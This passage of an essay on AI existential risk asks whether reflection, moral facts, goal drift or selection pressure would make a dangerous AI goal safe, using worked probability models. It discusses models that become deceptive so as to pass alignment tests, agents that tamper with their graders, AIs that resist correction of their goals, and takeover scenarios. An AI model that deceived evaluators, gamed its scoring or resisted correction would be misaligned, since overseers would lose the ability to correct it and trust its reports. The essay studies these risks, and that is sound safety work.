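The reply also doesn't show which kind of goal training would produce. An AI might hold its goals provisionally, as many people do, and we can't tell whether it does just by calling those goals "final".

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI would hold its goals provisionally. It would understand that a goal needs some value to justify it, and would drop a goal that had no such justification. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI could understand that people expect goals to be justified without requiring a justification for its own.

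If the argument works, requirement (b), that the original goal lasts until the AI has power, would fail. But an AI that rejected paperclips as pointless could still adopt a goal that is just as deadly. Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, but so is the hope of controlling a superhuman AI, because nobody can predict which values it would choose.

### When would moral facts protect people?

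Reflection might correct a bad goal if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism, points out that it isn't enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that it would defeat most of his argument. Even then, people would be safe only if morality favoured their survival and the AI acted on it in time. So there are five conditions:

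1. There are moral facts.
2. The AI finds out what they are.
3. They move it to act, strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. They favour human survival.
5. All this happens before the AI has done irreversible harm.

If each of the five conditions had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 percent.

Many experts accept the first condition. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism.

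In support of the second, some moral realists argue that an AI able to discover facts about numbers, which nobody can see or touch, could discover moral facts too. Others reply that false mathematics tends to produce contradictions, but a false morality can be consistent. If so, careful reasoning would make an AI's values more coherent, but it might only lead to the consistent set nearest the values the AI started with, and from most starting points that set would be wrong.

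### Knowing what is right without caring

The third condition is Dung's main subject. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. The orthogonality thesis allows this because it separates intelligence only from final goals, not from moral reasoning. But an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no motive to act on its moral conclusions.

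Current models show that moral understanding doesn't require superintelligence. Thorstad asked one to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that a powerful AI would misunderstand such instructions, but it isn't good evidence about what would motivate the AI.

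Moral internalism seems to close this gap. In its strong form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In the same survey, about 41 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward internalism, and about 45 percent rejected or leaned against it. Since 65 percent favour realism, about 27 percent would hold both views if the two were independent. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. The share of philosophers who hold a view is also not the probability that it is true.

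Many internalists defend only the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Stronger motives can also outweigh moral motivation.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't rule out catastrophe. He considers an amoralist, perhaps a professor of moral philosophy, who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist and deny only that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would likewise say that an AI that declared killing wrong, then turned everyone into paperclips, had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the AI would still have killed everyone.

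Dung discusses a different reason for hope, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, it might be hard to build a highly intelligent system without moral sensitivity. Dung replies that this concerns abilities, not goals. But being *responsive* to moral considerations, as Railton puts it, could mean more than knowing about them. If learning itself produced some tendency to act on them, Dung's distinction wouldn't fully answer Railton.

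Dung's evidence that a system's skill is separate from its goal comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers choose. Systems trained to play video games have learned to collect rewards by moving in circles forever, and have become very good at it. So in games, a system can be very skilled at pursuing a pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether this is also true of the much wider skills a superintelligence would need, since perhaps only some rewards could produce them.

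People do revise their final goals, so he also has to explain why an AI might not. One suggestion is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't change. But some people have starved themselves to death for a cause, so this makes people more like paperclip maximisers than they seem to be. He also suggests, more convincingly, that processes unrelated to reasoning may determine an AI's goals, even if that isn't true of people.

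### What if morality is against us, or arrives late?

The moral truth might not favour human survival. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström points out that human brains are nowhere near that efficient, so the AI would kill us. He cites a compromise from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which people would keep the Milky Way and the AI would use the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure. But an AI compelled to do what was best might reject that compromise.

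Müller and Cannon also accept that morality might favour human extinction, though they think "risk" would then be the wrong word. Dung says that we probably ought not to resist in that case. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive would hardly see reflection that leads to this conclusion as protection. On the definition used here, a goal can be both dangerous and morally correct.

The arguments from moral realism also don't establish when an AI would discover the moral truth. In the earlier factory example, the AI killed everyone in year 6 and came to care about people only in year 10, after long reflection. An AI in competition with others, or one that expected its developers to retrain it soon, would have a reason to act before reflecting on ethics. If an AI needed much more intelligence to discover the moral truth than to take over, the discovery would probably come too late.

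Häggström concludes that the possibility of moral realism lowers the probability of catastrophe but doesn't reduce it to zero, so the argument for existential risk stands. This is right but modest, since any probability above zero counts as a risk. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent. Müller and Cannon also end by saying that they could be wrong and that the stakes make the risk worth investigating.

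### Many possible endpoints

Reflection could change an AI's goals without leading every AI to the same goal. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. If agents can keep almost any goal, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always settles at the same point. Or there may be a moderate number of stopping points, each attracting the goals that start near it.

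A small difference at the start can then lead to a very different end point. Taking the cube root of 0.001 repeatedly gives 0.1, then about 0.46 and 0.77, and the numbers approach 1. Starting from −0.001, which is almost the same number but on the other side of zero, they approach −1. Häggström says that alignment researchers would in this case have to find out which stopping points are good and make sure an AI starts close enough to one of them.

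Yudkowsky and Soares think reflection is unlikely to correct a bad goal. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI will use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future, so if those preferences start out alien, they will probably end up alien. People also use their current values to revise their values, and few decide to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, even though that would spread their genes.

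They distinguish mistakes about the world from goals that people would find strange. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall sees that this goal leads to enormous cheesecakes, which by its own standards is a good result.

The process could also depend on accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their outlook on life to a particular thought they had at around the age of six. They doubt that they would have had the thought later, or that it would have had the same effect, if it had not occurred to them that day. Small accidents in an AI's early thinking might similarly lead one odd preference to dominate the rest.

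Reflection could remove good motives. An AI with a drive toward curiosity no longer needs that drive once it can calculate how valuable a piece of information is, and it may remove the drive unless it has become attached to being curious. It might remove kindness too. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* on whether AIs will fix their own flaws adds that an AI that doesn't care about people probably doesn't care about *caring* about them either. If developers instilled partly humane goals, an AI that reflected on them might undo that progress "in an afternoon".

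*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that people often become kinder as they grow wiser. It attributes this to many people being torn between spite and a wish for harmony, which reflection can strengthen. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just be more dangerous. An AI's inner conflicts might be stranger than a person's, perhaps between drives to encourage people's delusions and to make things up.

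This reasoning is a strong reply to the idea that intelligence by itself leads to kindness. It is weaker support for the claim that reflection makes matters worse, because an AI that judges its future preferences by its current ones would also preserve good values that it endorsed. Reflection also can't make an AI that wants only cheesecakes less kind, since it has no kindness to begin with. Reflection adds the most danger when developers have partly succeeded in giving an AI humane motives, and the outcome then depends on whether those motives guide how it revises its preferences.

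### Models that begin with human standards

Language models may start in a better position than the AIs in these examples. They learn from human writing, in which people condemn cruelty, argue about what is worth wanting and admire those who change for the better. If a model judged its own goals by the standards in that writing, it might reject paperclip maximisation for the same reasons we would. Häggström's point that an agent judges a new goal by its present standards would then support the hopeful view, which would not need moral facts. *Against Coercion* describes a similar possibility, in which an AI makes values that evolved in humans part of its own view of the world.

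In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested a limited kind of self-revision. He let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, test each new version in conversation and decide when to stop. Over 54 runs, he told them to make themselves happier, to make themselves better, or to do whatever they liked.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, and lasted even in a run with 101 rewrites. None of the 134 prompts the models wrote when they were free to choose contained words related to domination, manipulation or deception. But when the models were instructed to become happier, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user in 8 of 18 runs.

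The models also differed in how often they decided they were finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Many of the supposed improvements made no detectable difference or did harm. Stroganov had the models compare answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. They could not reliably tell GPT-4o's new versions from the old in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's new versions did worse than the old ones in 8 comparisons and better in 3.

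These results are mildly encouraging about where such models start. They are much weaker evidence about deeper self-modification, because the weights never changed, so each model judged all its revisions by the same trained standards. Stroganov also measured mainly the content of the prompts rather than whether the models followed them.

Reasoning may change the values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, using a list of ten basic values from psychology. Reasoning shifted the answers toward self-enhancement and toward conservation, which covers values such as security and tradition. Hedonism and achievement rose most, while power fell slightly. This is only indirect evidence, because the models weren't reflecting on their own goals, but it counts against assuming that more reasoning makes a model more altruistic.

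Some alignment researchers worry that a model with good values could abandon them through its own reasoning. An agent on a long task has to keep track of what each step is for. It might sort reviews to judge a product, and judge the product because a user asked it to. The same reasoning could extend to why it does what users ask. Its training gives no precise answer, because nobody wrote down its final goal.

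A model that reflects on its goal might conclude that the goal is to be helpful and harmless in the way its developers meant. Or it might decide that preventing harm comes first and requires controlling people for their own safety, or that it doesn't need people to supply its goals. It might also ask how its values would apply if it ran the world. That question is very different from the situations in which developers trained and tested it, so the model could give a terrible answer even if it had behaved well in millions of ordinary conversations.

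A kind ten-year-old rarely grows into a cruel adult, partly because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and the desire for approval keep working as the child grows up. A language model may have learned how kind people talk and act without having anything that plays this role when it reconsiders its goals.

Reflection could also make an AI's goals more stable. An agent that realises its goals compete for its time, and that it could lose some of them, has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking. If it did this while its standards were still humane, it might keep those standards as it became more powerful. But it would have to examine its goals closely to decide which to protect, and it might change its mind about them in the process.

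## Does drift reduce the danger if it does not run toward benevolence?

Changes to a dangerous goal reduce the danger only if enough of them produce safe goals, meaning any that aren't dangerous, whether harmless or benevolent. Suppose an AI system goes through ten generations before it gains decisive capability, where a generation might be a round of retraining or a newly built successor. In each generation, the system has a 30 percent chance of having its final goal replaced by one drawn at random from all possible goals, 1 percent of which are safe. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

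The original goal survives unchanged with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so the requirement that it last until the system has power will almost always fail. But a system that starts with a dangerous goal still ends with one about 99 percent of the time, because nearly every replacement is dangerous too.

Let r be the chance of a redraw in each generation, s the safe share of goals and n the number of generations. The chance of at least one redraw is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and only the last redraw matters. So:

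- A system that starts dangerous ends dangerous with probability 1 − s[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].
- A system that starts safe ends safe with probability (1 − r)ⁿ + s[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].

With the numbers above, the second probability is only about 4 percent. The result depends heavily on s:

| Safe share of goals | Danger after ten generations, starting dangerous | Danger after ten generations, starting safe |
|---|---|---|
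| 1% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 9.7% |

In every row, the starting goal makes a difference of less than three percentage points.

Drift can do much better if it has a direction. Suppose that in each generation a dangerous goal turns safe with probability a = 0.2, and a safe goal turns dangerous with probability b = 0.02. Developers might cause this by finding and correcting bad goals, or AIs might do it themselves if reflection tended to improve their goals. If qₙ is the chance that the system is dangerous after n generations, then

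qₙ = b/(a + b) + [q₀ − b/(a + b)](1 − a − b)ⁿ.

For a system that starts dangerous, q₀ is 1, and the danger falls to about 17 percent after ten generations. It eventually levels off at 0.02/0.22, or about 9 percent.

The random model is a special case of this one, with a = rs = 0.003 and b = r(1 − s) = 0.297. Random drift is therefore biased toward danger when most goals are dangerous. If 1 percent of goals are safe, a safe goal is 99 times as likely to turn dangerous in the next generation as a dangerous goal is to turn safe.

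These calculations cover only the system's goal in the tenth generation. If the system keeps drifting after it has decisive capability, a single dangerous generation may be long enough for it to kill everyone. With half of all goals safe and the same 30 percent chance of a redraw, a safe system has a 15 percent chance of turning dangerous in each generation, and about an 80 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten. With the drift that favours safety, the chance over ten generations is still about 18 percent.

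### How large is the safe share?

Whether drift reduces the danger depends on how likely each possible goal is to replace the original one. Nobody can count the possible goals, and counting wouldn't settle the matter. Someone could fill a list with modest goals, such as making exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on, and fill another with deadly ones, such as maximising each kind of object.

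AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to a fictional scenario about AI development, considers which goals training might give an imagined system called Agent-3. It might want to score highly on whatever measure its trainers use, to get things that happened to go along with high scores in training, or to gain knowledge, power or resources for their own sake. If drift replaced one of these goals with another, the new goal would be more likely to involve ordinary human tasks than a goal picked at random from all possible goals, but it would also be more likely to be a desire for power.

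Yudkowsky gives the best-known reason for expecting the safe share to be small. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail, because leaving out a single value can ruin the rest. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but is never bored, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on anyone's experience of them, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

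Yudkowsky doubts that such a mind would notice the problem and restore the missing value. He argues that boredom is not universal among intelligent agents, and that most possible agents would explore only as much as they needed to find a good option, then repeat it indefinitely. Improving human values, rather than changing them at random, also requires a standard of what is better, and he thinks only human brains contain that standard. An AI that had lost it would have no reason to want it back. In the model, this means that b is much larger than a.

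Adding a value may be less harmful than losing one. Let U measure human values completely, and let W be some unrelated goal. *On the fragility of values* argues that an agent maximising U + W would create a good world, as long as losing one unit of U matters little. For example, if W ranges only from 0 to 1, the agent will never give up more than one unit of U, because it can't gain more than one unit of W in return. The post concludes that values are fragile when someone first tries to define them, but fairly robust once they have been spelled out in full. The protection disappears if W has no upper limit, as when it counts paperclips.

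Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about how good the future would be if one set of values controlled it. It supports the view that few goals are benevolent, since a benevolent goal has to be safe when a very powerful agent acts on it everywhere. It shows much less about how many goals are harmless because they give an agent little reason to control anything. An AI with the goal of finishing today's task, or of having one paperclip, would leave the future to people even though it doesn't care about them.

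Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that AI preferences that are easy to satisfy aren't dangerous in themselves, even if developers never intended them. It compares them to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, but food is now relatively cheap, so hunger causes little trouble. The danger is that developers might create a situation where an AI's best way to get what it wants is to escape their control. So people might be able to make some goals safer by satisfying them, without changing the goals.

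Training may also favour goals with limits. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses "fitness-seekers", AIs that want whatever makes training select them, such as a high score. The commenter expects their misaligned preferences to be more limited in resources and time than those of schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later. If most redraws produced fitness-seekers, s could be far above 1 percent.

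However, a system can have several goals, and one ambitious goal is enough to make it dangerous. If a system has five independent goals and each has an 80 percent chance of being modest, the chance that all five are modest is about 33 percent. The modest goals would not limit the ambitious one, because once the AI had satisfied them, it could use all its remaining resources on the ambitious goal, which more resources would always advance.

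Drift into self-satisfaction also reduces the danger only in some cases. An AI that came to care only about its own score, like the hedonistic agents described earlier, would be safe if a perfect score took almost no resources and the AI didn't mind being switched off. But a mind that wants only to feel it is making discoveries, as in Yudkowsky's example, could still use every resource within reach to have more of those feelings.

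### Does competition favour dangerous goals?

Competition could make dangerous goals more common even if goals changed at random. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AIs differ from one another, later AIs resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at others' expense, intentionally or not.

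One of his examples is a company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" while a competitor's AI has to obey the law. The first AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies may copy it. He also expects the AIs least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

If 1 percent of AIs have power-seeking goals and spread 10 percent faster in each generation than the rest, they will make up half the population after about 48 generations and more than 99 percent after 100. No individual AI has to change its goal for this to happen. It might not take long, since Hendrycks thinks many generations of AIs could eventually pass within minutes.

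Much of what Hendrycks calls selfish doesn't require a dangerous goal, though. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves many people unemployed, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Selection for cheap and useful AIs would favour this kind of selfishness. It could contribute to the gradual disempowerment described earlier even if none of the AIs had the goal of disempowering people.

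Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet has produced many meek and obedient dogs. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, and developers similarly decide which AIs to build on and which to discard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason why AIs might lack the drives that evolution gave animals. An organism has to keep itself alive, whereas a language model produces outputs for other people's purposes and doesn't need to maintain itself.

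In the example above, developers could cancel the power-seeking AIs' 10 percent advantage and reverse the trend by removing just over 9 percent of them in each generation and leaving the other AIs alone. This seems easy only if developers can tell which AIs are power-seeking and want to remove them. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army might want AIs that are good at killing.

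They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Selection would then favour AIs that were good at surviving, whatever people thought of them. But intelligent AIs might plan their own development. Their existing goals would then guide the process, and blind selection would matter less.

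The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think feral conditions may be a closer comparison for AI than domestication. According to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They consider the comparison with domestication misleading because farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, while developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. They add that even if a company selects docile models, websites may favour versions that hold people's attention and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking.

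Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that websites and criminals are still breeders choosing traits for human purposes. He thinks having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AIs will end up with the same bad trait. This is a fair objection to calling the process blind evolution. But a goal that suits a criminal could be just as dangerous as one that evolved blindly, and a single system with such a goal might be enough for a catastrophe.

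The two sides also disagree about what would happen if feral AIs appeared. Müller and his co-authors compare trying to control them to using antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which hasn't been catastrophic. He assumes that defenders would have well-behaved AIs to help them. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

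### What do developers select for?

Developers' corrections make a model's goals safer only to the extent that the developers' tests detect dangerous goals. Experiments on current models show that retraining can remove much of a bad trait, but it can also hide the trait from standard tests. If developers repeatedly keep the models that pass, they may end up with models that are good at passing the tests but still have dangerous goals.

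*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models alignment testing as a selection pressure on a population of AIs. In most simulated cases, the population came to consist of deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. No single remedy prevented this without greatly reducing the models' fitness. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models was the only remedy that raised both fitness and true value while reducing deception.

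*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AIs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. If usefulness and deceiving evaluators both increase an AI's share of computing power, selection favours both. For example, an AI with 6 points for usefulness and 3 for deception would spread faster than an honest one with 8 points for usefulness. Harris suggests that people could reduce the risk by allocating computing power according to objective tasks rather than their own judgement.

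Objective tasks help only if AIs can't interfere with the scoring. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. In their own model, penalties encourage real compliance only if they are strong enough to deter misbehaviour but not so strong that AIs do better by evading control or faking compliance.

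Lo and Zhao also examine whether AIs could evolve to help people without being forced to. AIs that share the same weights and computers can all fail at once. People may be more willing to restore AIs that have helped them, so helping people would act as insurance against such failures.

Suppose, for illustration, that one generation in five brings such a failure. In normal generations, selfish AIs multiply by 2 and helpful ones by 1.5. After a failure, people restore all the helpful AIs, but only a tenth of the selfish ones survive. A lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is its normal growth factor raised to the power 0.8, times its post-failure growth factor raised to the power 0.2.

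| Share of helpful AIs in each generation | Growth when people restore only helpful AIs | Growth when all AIs can restore themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| All | 1.38 | 1.38 |

A mostly helpful lineage grows fastest while AIs depend on people. Once AIs can restore themselves, helping people only slows a lineage's growth, so the entirely selfish lineage grows fastest.

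Even while AIs depend on people, selection favours helpfulness only if people can tell accurately enough which AIs have helped them. Checking takes effort and also benefits people who don't check, so people may stop doing it. The degree of helpfulness that selection favours may also be too low for people to survive. But if AIs can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens them too. In Lo and Zhao's model, this keeps AIs from wiping people out.

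If the model is right, drift could change direction just when a system gains decisive capability. Until then, developers can correct the system and it may need people to run its computers, but afterward it may not need anyone. Lo and Zhao find that helpful behaviour established through control can gradually erode once the controls end, unless something else keeps rewarding it. Measurements of the safe share or of *a* from before that point could therefore be a poor guide to what happens later.

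### Where would unstable goals settle?

Drift might not go on forever. One argument is that there are many bad stable goals and that an unstable system will eventually end up with one. A system that becomes a competent paperclip maximiser, for instance, will protect its goal and stop drifting.

But the same could be true of safe stable goals. If each generation brings a 4 percent chance of settling on a dangerous goal and a 1 percent chance of settling on a safe one, the system will eventually settle on a safe goal with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20 percent. This figure doesn't depend on how many unstable goals the system passes through first or how many generations that takes. The argument therefore needs dangerous stable goals to be easier to reach than safe ones, not just more numerous.

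People seem to be a counterexample, since they rarely drift into cruelty. Besides the brain mechanisms already mentioned, this may be partly because they depend on others and lack the power to ignore social pressure. A superintelligent AI would need people's approval much less, so its goals might drift in ways that ours don't.

Competition can also make goals stable without any AI deciding to protect them. Harris considers a population in which every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. He proves that if there is an upper limit to how fast AIs can spread, the locked ones eventually take over.

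A locked lineage that doubles each generation would outgrow a changing one that starts at the same size but grows by an average factor of 1.8 because some of its new designs fail. The locked lineage would make up about 74 percent of the total after ten generations and over 99 percent after fifty. If the locked copies keep their goals as well as their designs, stable goals will become the norm. Those goals will come from AIs that were good at getting resources, and they may or may not be good for people. If there is no upper limit on how fast a design can spread, however, much faster-spreading designs can keep arriving and displacing the locked ones.

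### Good goals drift too

Whatever makes bad goals unstable may also make good ones unstable. A system that often loses its goals in retraining could lose a concern for human welfare as easily as a desire for paperclips. Accurate copying and error correction would preserve either goal. The table shows what happens in both models if goals change a tenth as often.

| Kind of drift | Starting goal | Danger after ten generations | Danger if goals change a tenth as often |
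|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with 1% of goals safe | Dangerous | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Random, with 1% of goals safe | Safe | 96.2% | 26.0% |
| Toward safety | Dangerous | 16.7% | 81.9% |
| Toward safety | Safe | 8.3% | 1.8% |

If drift is random and few goals are safe, stability does a great deal of good when a system starts safe. It does almost no harm when the system starts dangerous, because drift would probably not have made it safe anyway. If drift favours safety, stability does a lot of harm when the system starts dangerous, because it prevents a likely improvement, and only a little good when the system starts safe.

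Drift reduces the danger only if its long-run result is safer than the starting point. Let p be the chance that a new system has a dangerous goal, and s the share of goals that are safe. Random drift moves that chance toward 1 − s, so it helps only if p is greater than 1 − s. If 1 percent of goals are safe, developers would have to start with a dangerous goal more than 99 percent of the time for drift to help. If they do so 30 percent of the time, which may be closer to Hanson's view that early goals will mostly be acceptable, ten generations of random drift raise the danger to about 97 percent. The drift toward safety helps only if p is above about 9 percent.

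Drift doesn't affect good and bad goals in exactly the same way. Ontological crises, for instance, may damage benevolent goals more than simple dangerous ones. Developers push the other way by trying to change bad goals and keep good ones. But an AI that protects its goal will resist correction most when the goal is dangerous, since that is when developers want to change it.

It may be as easy to keep an AI's goal fixed on something good as on paperclips, but someone first has to give the AI a good goal and recognise that they have succeeded. Some people overlook this step when they infer that if fixing an AI's goal on paperclips is easy, fixing it on something good should be just as easy. If developers make a system's goals permanent before knowing what they are, they give up the chance to correct them. They can keep that chance by leaving the goals open to change, but then they have to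 prevent later training, or someone else with access to the system, from replacing a good goal with a bad one.

An alternative is to let an AI's goals change, but only within safe limits. A benevolent AI could revise its aims as it learned more about what people need, while a safeguard blocked any revision that would make it dangerous. Its particular goals could then be quite unstable without becoming dangerous. But its designers would have to specify accurately which goals are dangerous, and the safeguard itself would have to stay intact through all the changes it was meant to control.
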